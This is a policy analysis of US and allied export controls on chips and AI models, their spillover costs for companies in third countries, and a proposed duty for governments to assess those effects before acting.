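### Satellite navigation

Europe has paid for a backup to an ally's technology before. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS). Until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone led Europe to fund its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances of access to AI will be even less credible, because private companies own the models and also answer to shareholders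 and creditors.

Galileo began offering services in 2016, 16 years after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal. A study of the first few of those years would have found almost no loss of GPS users. European governments feared that the United States might deny them GPS, but they also wanted work for their space companies, so only part of Galileo's cost is a spillover of American control over GPS.

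The cost of Europe's navigation satellites is a poor guide to what a state would have to spend on AI. A satellite works for a decade or more, but a leading AI model falls behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of the final training run for such models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A state that wanted to keep up would have to spend far more every year, whereas Europe mainly has to maintain and replace its satellites.

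### Replacing American tools and parts

Chinese chip factories have the strongest reason to replace American machines, because US controls target them. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, describes a growing "design-out" of American toolmakers, in which Chinese factories choose suppliers from China or third countries, partly because they doubt that American companies will deliver reliably. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers that stand to gain from looser controls, funded this CSIS report.

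Customers' move to other suppliers is hard to see in total sales, since the largest American toolmakers' revenue from China was still growing in 2024. But factories that were stockpiling American machines could also have been testing replacements for their next production lines.

The Chinese factories are the target of the controls, so their switch to other suppliers is not itself a spillover. A Japanese toolmaker that replaces an American supplier does benefit from a spillover, but the benefit may not last. The December 2024 US rules covered some tools made outside the United States, and the MATCH Act would cover more. Each such rule gives Chinese factories another reason to buy Chinese machines instead of Japanese ones.

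China's government has also pushed buyers to replace American chips more than they would have on their own. After the United States allowed limited exports of H200 chips, the Chinese government discouraged the country's AI developers from buying them to steer demand toward Chinese chips, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The H200 is better than the domestic chips available to those developers.

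Companies outside China can redesign their products to avoid US export controls. For example, the maker of a $50 million machine with $15 million of controlled American parts can replace $5 million of them with European ones and get below the 25% threshold above which US rules apply. European satellite makers did something similar after the United States moved commercial satellites to its arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), in 1999. Thales Alenia Space built "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts, and China launched some of them.

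The chip rules leave less room for avoiding controls by removing American parts, because the foreign direct product rule can cover a chip that has none. To fall outside that rule, a designer would need non-American design software and a factory without essential American equipment.

### Sovereign AI and the marketing of alternatives

Governments were investing in "sovereign AI", meaning AI capability under national control, well before June 2026. In April 2026, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* linked the growth of these programs to unpredictable US technology policy. The sums below come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who also list what each government would still depend on.

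| Program | Size | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion reportedly deployed at home and abroad since early 2024 | American chips and export conditions |
| Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN) | Over $100 billion planned | American rules on technology |
| EU (InvestAI) | Target of €200 billion | Imported chips, expensive electricity |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion for public computing power; a £500 million investment phase for its Sovereign AI Unit | Continued access to American models |

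These budgets do not measure the cost of export controls. All four programs began before the June order, and they also pay for jobs, domestic industry and services in national languages. Much of the money does not reduce dependence on the United States either. A government that builds its own data center may no longer need an American cloud company, but it still needs American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, in which about 70% of projects had a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American.

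The order gave sellers of other models a selling point. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a license that lets any company download and run it, and promoted its availability across borders. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." The city government of Rio de Janeiro also published a model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three releases responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising, but work on the models must have begun earlier, since developing them takes more than a day or two.

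Investors also bid up shares in Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, by as much as 48%, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). Some of that gain may reflect the quality of the new model.

There is less evidence that customers changed contracts because of the order. CEPA gives no figures for its claim that customers are looking elsewhere. One American startup, Lindy, did move all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Its chief executive said the switch saved millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

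Allied governments had more reason to worry than startups did. The advisory firm Dragoman writes that US intelligence partners in the Five Eyes group (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) spent months securing access to Mythos for their agencies and banks, then lost it. L in the formula is large for these governments, so a backup may be worth buying even at a high price.

### Did the June order raise Chinese models' share?

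The most cited evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of AI models through one connection. It publishes how many tokens (fragments of text) each model reads and writes. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes its records up to November 2025. The 2026 figures below come from ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* (2026), JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), and two Yicai Global reports, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

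| Period | Chinese models' share of all OpenRouter tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, lowest week | 1.2% (open-weight models only) | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Year to November 2025, average | 13% (open-weight models only) | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Late February 2026 | At least 44% | ITC.ua |
| July 2026 | Nearly two-thirds | JDN |
| September 7–13, 2026 | At least 48% | Yicai Global |
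| November 16–22, 2026 | At least 53% | Yicai Global |

The rows marked "at least" give the leading Chinese models' share of all tokens on the platform. Including less popular Chinese models would raise these figures, so the table cannot show whether Chinese models' total share has fallen since July.

The June 12 order cannot explain most of the rise in Chinese models' share, because about two-thirds of the increase from 1% to their July share had happened by late February. According to JDN, Chinese models led American models on almost every day from March 19.

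New model releases fit the timing better than the order does. Aubakirova and colleagues found that usage jumped when developers released strong open-weight models and stayed higher afterward. DeepSeek released its V4 model in late April 2026 and became the most used developer on OpenRouter in June, with 18% to 24% of all tokens. Someone looking only at the June figures could easily attribute that gain to the order.

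Price matters even more. According to Gordon (2026), a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5. A company that needs a billion output tokens a month would pay $3,480 instead of $50,000. For routine work that either model can do, C in the formula is negative, so the company would switch even if it didn't fear a cutoff.

Chinese models' weekly share among US companies on OpenRouter rose further after June. It had peaked at 46%, according to Park (2026), citing a CNBC investigation published on July 7. Later that month, Bloomberg put it at about 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The order may have contributed, since American customers lost Fable 5 too. But Chinese developers released new models in the same weeks, and the two reports may not count the same companies.

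A better test would compare American customers with foreign ones. The order was directed at foreigners, so if fear of another order drove customers to Chinese models, those models' share should have grown faster among customers outside the United States. OpenRouter records its customers' billing locations, so researchers with access to that data could check.

The American share can fall without customers leaving. JDN calculates that monthly traffic on OpenRouter grew from about 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion 11 months later. If Chinese models handled two-thirds of the later total, all other models still handled about 127 trillion, six times the whole platform's traffic in September 2025. Much of the Chinese gain therefore came from new work rather than work that American models lost.

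OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market, because it leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. In spending data from the payments company Ramp, the share of AI-buying customers that paid for platforms offering open-weight models rose only from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

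### How far customers can really leave

Token counts do not show how many of Anthropic's customers left in June and came back after July 1, but spending suggests that many stayed or returned. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending there. Switching suppliers is also easy on such a platform, so a customer who left for three weeks could easily return, unlike a chip factory that has rebuilt a production line around other machines.

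Few countries could replace American models with their own. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for leading AI, and that all 50 top-ranked models come from those two countries. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Mistral, the best-known European developer, had 0.6% of OpenRouter's traffic over the year that JDN examined.

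A country with a more modest goal can spend tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars on data centers that run open-weight models for its government and essential services. These models would do much routine security work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code. But the country would rely on others to release good open-weight models, and most of those now come from China.

China's government may restrict exports of Chinese AI models. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list and required exporters to register transfers of them immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft covers the weights of models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI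 export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a training threshold of 10^26 operations, the same number the United States used in the AI Diffusion Rule.

The draft is milder than those thresholds suggest. It excludes technology that is already public, promises simplified procedures such as automatic licenses for open-source exports, and does not restrict ordinary online access to Chinese models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. The risk is that future models will not be released as downloadable weights, leaving customers with increasingly outdated ones.

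US government action can also cut customers off from Chinese models. Many startups use these models through American hosting companies to keep their data in the United States, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. In July 2026, reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models led Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies to defend open models publicly. Customers who run a large model on their own also need hardware subject to export controls. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3. Since the November 2026 rule took effect, Nvidia has needed a US license to sell its advanced chips to a Brazilian or Malaysian company without an American parent.

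Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise organizations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, and to keep their own copy of one open model's weights. If the Danish bank had an American and a Chinese supplier, each with a 5% yearly risk of a cutoff, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 0.25% if the two risks were unrelated. The real chance is probably higher, because one dispute between the United States and China could lead both governments to impose restrictions.

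## What governments knew and estimated before they acted

U.S. officials generally knew that their export controls would affect companies in friendly countries, and they often exempted some of those companies or gave them more time. They published very few estimates of the harm. Most of the figures in the rules are counts of license applications, which are a poor measure of lost sales, idle car plants or software that stops working.

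An exemption is good evidence that officials foresaw an effect, but weak evidence that they measured it. If an agency bans a chemical but lets hospitals keep buying it for six months, it must have known that hospitals use the chemical. It may not know how many depend on it, or whether six months is long enough to find a substitute. It may have written the exemption because one hospital complained, without studying the others.

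The table covers the five main US measures. It includes only public estimates, because officials may have made others that they kept secret.

| US measure | Did officials expect effects on third parties? | Public official estimate | Relief at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip and equipment rule | Yes | 1,700 more license applications a year | Temporary license for supply chains; a year's permission for allied factories in China |
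| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Yes | 800 more submissions | 18 partner countries largely exempt; four months before companies had to comply |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | For Nexperia, yes, according to reports; for its customers, unclear | About 245 license applications a year, inferred from the later suspension | Transition period |
| June 2026 directive | Yes, since it covered every foreign person | None with the letter | None; first relief after two weeks |
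| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Yes | None in BIS's announcement | 90 days for existing operators; exemptions for some uses and for American-owned buyers |

### Why the rules contain so few figures

US agencies normally publish a draft of a major rule, take comments and analyze the costs. Export controls skip most of these steps. In the October 2022 rule, BIS stated that the rule was not a "significant regulatory action" under Executive Order 12866, which governs cost-benefit reviews, because it concerned a military or foreign affairs function. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts export control rules from having to be published in draft for comment first. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to study a rule's effects on small businesses only when they have to publish a draft, so BIS did not prepare that study either.

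The Paperwork Reduction Act still required BIS to estimate how long people would spend on its forms. BIS expected 1,700 more license applications a year at 29.4 minutes each, or about 833 hours in total, which is less than half of what one full-time employee works in a year.

This figure does not separate American applicants from foreign ones. It also excludes the time companies spend working out whether they need a license and the sales they abandon because they expect a refusal. BIS applied a presumption of denial to most advanced chips for China, so many companies had little reason to apply. A stricter control can therefore lead to fewer applications and a lower official estimate of the burden.

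BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) calls the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses worldwide, a "significant regulatory action." It cites executive orders that direct agencies to assess costs and benefits and that stress the importance of quantifying them. But the statement that follows gives only the number of extra submissions, 800. An application takes 29.6 minutes and a submission under a license exception takes about 1.5 hours, so the total would be between roughly 400 and 1,200 hours.

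The harm to third parties is easier to estimate than the value of keeping advanced chips away from a hostile military, which officials could reasonably say nobody can quantify. BIS could have asked Polish cloud companies how many chips they planned to buy and compared the answer with Poland's quota.

### The temporary license of October 2022

Many companies outside China send chips there for assembly or testing and then sell them elsewhere. Without an exemption, a South Korean company that sent advanced AI chips to a Chinese plant for testing and then sold them in Germany would have needed a US license as soon as the rule applied. BIS issued a temporary general license that let such companies continue from October 21, 2022 to April 7, 2023. Its stated purpose was to avoid disrupting supply chains that served customers outside China. It did not cover companies headquartered in China or deliveries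 to Chinese end users.

Officials clearly foresaw this effect, but in the same rule BIS asked companies how important the temporary license was, how far their supply chains depended on Chinese companies, and why BIS might need to extend the license. An advance assessment would have covered these questions. This suggests that BIS didn't know how large the problem was and used the temporary license to find out, though it may have had its own figures and wanted to check them.

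BIS released the rule on October 7, and its provisions on foreign-made chips took effect two weeks later. Shipments already on their way had until November 7 to arrive. BIS also published a model certificate that suppliers could pass along a supply chain, and expected it to limit the burden on companies. Public comments came only after the rule was in force, and BIS extended the deadline for them to January 31, 2023.

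Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS drew on the comments in its next round of rules, in October 2023. These rules added two temporary licenses for work on behalf of companies based in less sensitive countries, and a presumption of approval for some products that face foreign competition. In that month's chip rule, BIS wrote that it had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade". Public consultation thus worked as a delayed assessment that could improve the 2023 rules, but companies had already borne the first year's costs.

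The Commerce Department later acknowledged a longer-term cost of export controls, saying they "may reduce…funds available for corporate R&D" by shrinking the market. SIA (2024), the American chip industry's trade association, quoted this passage to BIS from the department's recent assessment of the US microelectronics industry. The assessment concerned American industry, but a Japanese toolmaker that loses sales in China faces the same problem.

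### Foreign users in the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS wrote in the AI Diffusion Rule that it had spent the previous year studying possible controls with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. It concluded that the world could not gain the full benefits of advanced AI unless approved organizations outside the United States could obtain large quantities of chips or the models themselves. It added that these organizations might find useful applications that American companies would miss.

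BIS left open-weight models uncontrolled because it judged that their economic and social benefits "currently outweigh" the risks. It named small research groups that study model safety and small companies that build translation software among the beneficiaries. BIS thus weighed third-party interests, but it gave no figures for how many people would benefit or by how much.

The quotas suggest that BIS did not tailor the rule to each country's needs. India and Malta would have had the same default quota, although India has more than 2,000 times as many people. A forecast of demand in each country would hardly have produced the same number for both. BIS did consider how much computing power AI training requires, since it intended the quotas to let buyers develop any model short of the most advanced.

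BIS chose the 18 partner countries because it believed their governments guarded against diversion and their companies would use AI in ways that served common interests. It must therefore have known that it was leaving out the other EU members, even if it did not estimate what they would lose.

The most useful protection was the four-month delay before companies had to comply, which BIS said would give them time to understand the rule and comment on it. The comment period ended on the compliance date, so BIS could not have considered the last comments before the obligations began. Still, foreign governments and companies had time to object, and BIS abandoned the rule before that date. A new president had taken office in the meantime, so the objections may not have been decisive.

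### What officials knew about Nexperia

BIS wrote the affiliates rule to close a loophole and to match the Treasury Department's 50% rule for sanctions, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). Officials knew the rule would cover at least one allied company, since they had reportedly warned the Dutch government about Nexperia more than three months before BIS published it.

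If the account of that warning is accurate, US officials foresaw and accepted the effect on Nexperia. But the reported discussion was about who owned and ran the company, so it doesn't show that anyone in Washington had considered Honda or Bosch. To predict the shortage, officials there would have had to anticipate how the Dutch and Chinese governments would react.

Officials had recently seen what happens when cheap chips run out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in a report on BIS's chip controls that shortages during the pandemic affected many industries (GAO). Although the particular chain of events was hard to foresee, officials could have foreseen the general danger of disrupting a large supplier of car chips. The effect on carmakers is therefore probably one they could have examined but did not, unless they did so in private.

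BIS's paperwork estimate could not have revealed losses like the roughly $1 billion that Honda expected, because Honda was not applying for a license. BIS expected the first suspension of the rule to reduce license applications by 245, according to PolicyRisk's *One-Year Halt on Tighter Export Rules for Watchlisted Firms*, a summary of the official notice. This suggests that BIS expected about 245 applications, or some 120 hours of form-filling, in a year with the rule in force.

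BIS then suspended the rule as part of a deal with China, not because of a study of the damage. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) classified the extension as "not significant" for the purposes of cost-benefit review, which is understandable for a notice that only postpones a burden. But if the rule returns on January 10, 2027, BIS will be able to use a year of company accounts and production data that it did not have in 2025.

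### Ninety minutes in June 2026

An is-informed letter, such as the one that gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, does not include the economic or paperwork sections that accompany a rule. Officials could tell without a study that the June 2026 directive would affect foreigners, because it covered them by definition.

It is less clear whether officials expected American customers to lose access too, although they had probably accepted that outcome. They would have learned from a short conversation with Anthropic about compliance that it could not separate foreign users from American ones.

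The Commerce Department had also already described what foreign users stood to lose. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS justified its control on model weights partly on the grounds that people abroad would still have access to the most advanced models through applications and programming interfaces. It said this access could bring the benefits of AI to users worldwide while protecting national security. Seventeen months later, the department cut off the same kind of access to two models.

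Officials may have had good reasons to change their minds, since models had become much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, but they did not address the earlier argument when they gave their reasons.

### Who assessed the remote-access rule

In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the remote-access rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS processes the license applications and has the most direct knowledge of the trade, so its views on the likely effects would have been valuable. The announcement does not indicate whether the drafters asked for them.

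The drafters foresaw some effects, since they wrote exemptions and gave existing operators time to apply for licenses. The announcement explains the rule's purpose but contains no estimate of how many operators the rule will affect or what they will lose.

Any estimate of the rule's cost would depend heavily on what the drafters thought the law already required. BIS now interprets its 2023 rules as already prohibiting some rentals to Chinese companies without a license. Suppose a Malaysian operator earned $40 million a year from such rentals and now has to stop. The rule costs the operator $40 million a year if the estimate starts from what it was actually doing, but nothing if it starts from the law as BIS now interprets it, because those rentals were already prohibited.

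The first comparison is more realistic. According to WilmerHale, BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it lacked that power. National Law Review expects BIS's new position to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. If they did not know of the restriction, they had no reason to plan for the loss.

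The rule took effect on November 19, four days after BIS announced it. Morrison Foerster writes that the industry generally anticipated some of the rule's changes but not others, so the drafters probably did not consult companies widely on the whole text. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027, and existing operators that serve large Chinese customers need their licenses by February 17, so officials have 29 days between those dates to change the requirement in response to comments.

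BIS asks for evidence of side effects when American customers might suffer them. Since January 2026, companies that want case-by-case review of H200-class chip sales to China have had to certify that US supply is sufficient and that the sales will not delay American orders. They must also provide supporting data, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. BIS could similarly test whether a measure would delay orders in Japan or Brazil. Such a test would be harder to apply to a general rule than to a single sale, but the existing requirement shows that BIS can obtain this kind of information before it decides.

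### Notice and consultation in allied countries

Allied governments gave companies more warning of their equipment controls. Japan published a draft almost four months before its rule applied and took public comments for about a month. The Dutch government told its parliament of its plans almost six months ahead. Both governments were restricting their own manufacturers, which could move their investments elsewhere and were few enough to consult easily. The advance notice is therefore weak evidence that either government considered effects in third countries.

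The European Commission went further when it revised the EU's dual-use rules, holding a public consultation and publishing an impact assessment with its 2016 proposal, which led to the regulation now in force. The assessment compared ways of reforming the whole system and did not cover any particular chip control, but it shows that a government can analyze an export control law before adopting it. In the United Kingdom, ministers publish an explanatory memorandum with new export control regulations. The memorandum includes a section on the regulations' impact, but ministers normally prepare a full assessment only when they expect substantial costs.

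Advance notice can also worsen the spillovers by encouraging early purchases, like those that increased allied toolmakers' sales to China. If the United States had published a draft of its October 2022 rule and waited six months, Chinese buyers could have stocked up on the chips the rule was meant to deny them. Governments can consult a few affected companies or allies in confidence, but small companies they overlook would still have no say.

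Acting quickly also limited what the Dutch government could assess before its September 2025 order on Nexperia. The government said the company could keep producing normally, which the order did allow, but this assurance did not account for the Chinese export ban that hurt Nexperia's customers.

### Classified analysis and outside audits

The US government may have estimated much more than it published. The AI Diffusion Rule describes a year of work with intelligence agencies, and officials may have attached economic forecasts to classified papers. They may also have had a legitimate reason to keep forecasts of harm to allies secret. If they had published a study showing that much of Europe's car industry relied on one packaging plant in Dongguan, China would have known where to apply pressure.

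Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of totals. An agency could publish the number of foreign companies it expects a rule to affect, or a range for their lost sales, without naming the vulnerable ones. The Commerce Department has also publicly admitted that controls may reduce research budgets, which suggests that officials do not regard all economic costs as secret.

Congress has mostly examined whether the controls are too loose. A House Foreign Affairs Committee review of BIS in December 2023 criticized the agency mainly for approving too many sales to China. Lawmakers who share that concern have little reason to ask how the controls harm a Dutch or Malaysian company. Auditors could ask BIS for its unpublished estimates of effects on third parties, but for the remote-access rule they would also need papers from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

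## What a duty to assess effects on third parties would require

A duty to assess would require a government to write down whom an export control will affect in other countries, and by how much, before imposing it. None of the closest American, European or international rules clearly requires this for chips or AI models. Most protect the state's own economy. The strongest protections for outsiders concern food and pollution.

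### The parts of the duty

How much the duty demands depends on six choices. The table gives a version that a government could realistically carry out.

| Choice | Workable version |
|---|---|
| Who assesses | The officials who draft the control, with a second agency checking their work |
| Which third parties count | Those who depend on the controlled supply and cannot replace it quickly, even if they need no license themselves |
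| What officials estimate | Number of companies or users, range of losses and gains, time needed to find a substitute, likely foreign reactions |
| When | Before the control takes effect, or within a week in an emergency |
| What they publish | A summary with ranges; lawmakers receive the secret parts |
| What follows if the harm is large | Officials must ease it or explain in writing why they will not |

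The duty should apply to whoever drafts a rule. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the November 2026 remote-access rule, so a duty that bound only BIS would not have covered it.

Choosing which third parties to assess is harder. A rule that counted only companies that need a license would have left out Honda in 2025, but assessing every customer of every customer would take too long. Suppose a control might stop a factory that makes 40% of Europe's supply of a simple chip. Carmakers with four weeks of stock belong in the assessment if they need six months to approve another supplier, but not if they can switch in a week.

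### Assessing, notifying, consulting, easing and compensating

Suppose a government plans to stop exports of a chemical that a South Korean battery plant uses. Officials would assess the effect by estimating that the plant will close for six weeks. They would notify Seoul by announcing the date in advance, and consult it by hearing its objections before deciding. They would minimize the harm by letting the plant keep buying until it finds another supplier, and compensate for it by paying for the lost production.

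A government can do any of these things without the others. American officials reportedly warned the Dutch government about Nexperia in June 2025, but there is no public sign that they had estimated what carmakers would lose.

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, separated some of these duties in a case about a paper-pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay. Uruguay had assessed the mill's environmental effects but broke a treaty by not informing the two countries' joint river commission before authorizing the project, according to the court's summary of its 2010 judgment, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*. The duty to negotiate gave Argentina no veto. Once the negotiation period ended, Uruguay could build "at its own risk", as International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute* explains. Maljean-Dubois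 and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the court's distinction between procedural and substantive duties artificial because it ruled out compensation.

### American law

The Export Administration Act of 1979 came closer to imposing a duty toward third parties than current US law does. Under the act, the president could impose foreign policy controls only after making several findings (*Foreign policy controls*, US Code, 2015). One was that other countries' reactions were unlikely to defeat the control or "to be counterproductive to United States foreign policy interests". The president also had to consult cooperating countries "at the earliest appropriate opportunity" and report to Congress before acting.

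The finding about foreign reactions protected American policy, so a Dutch company's losses mattered only if they might lead the Dutch government to do something the US government disliked. Controls imposed for national security reasons fell under a separate section.

The act's food provision was much stronger. The State Department or the US foreign aid agency had to determine whether a proposed food control "would cause measurable malnutrition". If so, the control could not go ahead unless the president found that it was necessary for national security or that the food would not reach the people who most needed it. Congress would then receive the reasons. The provision protected people in the country that would lose the food, which was usually the target country rather than a third one. But it had most of the parts of a workable duty, including an assessor outside the department that wrote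 the control, a single test, and a default outcome that the president could override.

Congress also found in 1979 that unreasonable restrictions on world supplies can "retard the growth and development of nations" (text reproduced by Justia). It was at least partly concerned with American access to other countries' goods, since *Public Law 96-72* (1979) made it US policy to use export controls to get foreign countries to lift their own restrictions.

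ECRA repealed these provisions in 2018. Under the US Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), officials must fully consider the effect on the American economy before using export controls, and they must keep evaluating the effect on American technological leadership. BIS must also have a process for checking whether foreign suppliers offer comparable products. This process can reveal that an ally will gain sales, but its purpose is to find out whether the control will work. The law directs the president to seek other governments' cooperation in adopting similar controls. It has no counterpart to the old test of foreign reactions or to the malnutrition rule.

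ECRA gives the American defense industry most of the protections that foreign companies lack. Before granting a license, officials must assess the export's effect on that industry, using information that the applicant must supply. They must refuse the license if they find a "significant negative impact", which the law defines in terms of production, availability and skilled jobs. Congress evidently thought that officials could do this kind of analysis quickly, since it also urged them to decide most applications within 30 days.

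Before US officials license some exports to a state that supports terrorism, they must tell Congress how the sale would affect military strength in the region and US relations with countries there. They do not have to give Congress a similar analysis when blocking a sale cuts off a friendly country's supply.

The general US system for analyzing regulations gives little weight to effects on foreigners. Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of rules with large economic effects, usually $100 million a year or more. White House guidance from 2003, which the Trump administration restored in 2025, tells agencies to focus on effects on US citizens and residents. If they also study effects abroad, "these effects should be reported separately." An agency following this guidance could report Japanese or Malaysian losses, but it does not have to.

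In October 2022, BIS relied on the order's exemption for military and foreign affairs rules, which does not cover rules on "the import or export of non-defense articles and services". US law generally uses the term "defense articles" only for items on the State Department's munitions list, which does not include commercial AI chips. Critics can therefore reasonably argue that the order already required an analysis, although BIS did not interpret it that way.

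### European law

The European Commission has agreed to assess proposals likely to have "significant economic, environmental or social impacts". That commitment covers the Commission's own proposals, so it did not apply when the Netherlands restricted ASML's exports under national powers.

One duty in the EU's treaties protects outsiders by requiring the EU to "take account of the objectives of development cooperation" in policies likely to affect developing countries. If the EU adopted a chip control that slowed a data center project in Indonesia, officials would have to consider that effect but would not have to quantify it. The provision would not cover a rich country such as South Korea.

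Under the EU's dual-use regulation, a government that controls an unlisted item for public security must tell the Commission and the other member states "the precise reasons for the measures". This duty to notify protects the other member states. Governments must also consider the risk of misuse when they decide license applications, which protects people the exported goods might harm. Neither provision requires officials to consider who will be harmed if the goods do not arrive.

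### Trade and environmental law

The wording closest to a general duty toward third parties was adopted under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world trade treaty. Article XXI lets states depart from the treaty's rules for security reasons. GATT's *Decision Concerning Article XXI of the General Agreement* (1982) recognizes that governments using this exception "should take into consideration the interests of third parties which may be affected", and provides that other members "should be informed to the fullest extent possible".

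This decision covers the right people, but it is weak because the sentence on third parties is in the preamble and uses "should". Governments may still withhold information they consider essential to their security. *Questions about the 1982 Decision and Article XXI of the GATT* describes the text as setting out basic procedural guidelines. A government could comply by briefly considering its allies, without keeping a written record.

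Environmental law has a firmer duty. The Climate Litigation Database quotes the court's holding in the pulp mill case that general international law may now require an assessment where an industrial project risks "a significant adverse impact in a transboundary context". According to *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, published by the European Society of International Law, a later case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua established that a state must first find out whether there is a risk of significant harm, and must carry out a full assessment only if there is. The duty protects neighboring states, and the court left the contents of the assessment to each government.

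The court developed this duty for physical harm and has not applied it to lost sales or lost access to software. Officials could follow the same two steps for export controls, writing a full assessment only when a short check revealed a serious risk.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument for a duty has five premises:

1. Export controls do real harm to third parties.
2. Officials can foresee much of this harm.
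3. They can estimate it without defeating the control.
4. The estimates would change some decisions.
5. States owe this effort to people outside their borders.

Honda's expected loss of about $1 billion and the idle shifts at Bosch are good evidence of harm to third parties. But allied toolmakers as a group probably sold more to China after the early controls, and the June 2026 order probably did modest harm to most businesses. The gains and losses go to different people, so ASML's extra orders do not help a Bosch worker on unpaid leave. The mixed record is a good reason to start with a short check, so that officials do not have to do a long study of a harmless rule.

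Officials can foresee the general pattern, in which strict controls encourage buyers to look elsewhere, because it has happened before. Examples in Reinsch's CSIS column on Anthropic include US controls on night vision equipment, commercial satellites, high-performance computers and encryption. The details are much harder to predict. Hardly anyone could have forecast the series of Dutch, Chinese and court decisions that cut off Nexperia's customers, and economists still disagree about the size of effects that have already happened.

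However, officials can assess dependence without predicting events. They did not need to know that China would block Nexperia's exports to ask which companies would stop production if its Dongguan plant did. Some forecasts are also fairly accurate. In 2005 Uruguay's environmental agency expected the pulp mill to release 20 tonnes of phosphorus a year, and the mill released about 15 tonnes in 2008 (International Court of Justice, 2010). A foreign government's response is much harder to forecast than a mill's discharge, so an assessment of an export control should give ranges and identify which ones are guesses.

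Secrecy, urgency and stockpiling make it harder to assess a control without weakening it. The 1979 act dealt with secrecy by letting the president send parts of the report to Congress in classified form. ECRA recommends that at least half the members of one advisory committee on emerging technology hold security clearances so that officials can share classified information with them. A government could ask advisers with clearances to check its estimates without publishing a list of its allies' weak points.

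Officials sometimes have to act quickly, as they believed they did when they learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak. The US and British governments had both reviewed the model before its release, according to CEPA, so they could already have gathered basic facts about its users. In a true emergency, officials could act first and assess the effects soon afterward. The deadline for the assessment would have to be short. The June order lasted about 18 days, so a 30-day deadline would have fallen after it ended.

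Stockpiling is a more serious problem. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* claimed that Chinese firms stockpiled aggressively before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date of May 15, 2025, and warned that any delay would lead to more. Anthropic wanted the government to strengthen the rule, so it had an interest in making this argument, but buyers have also stockpiled ahead of other controls.

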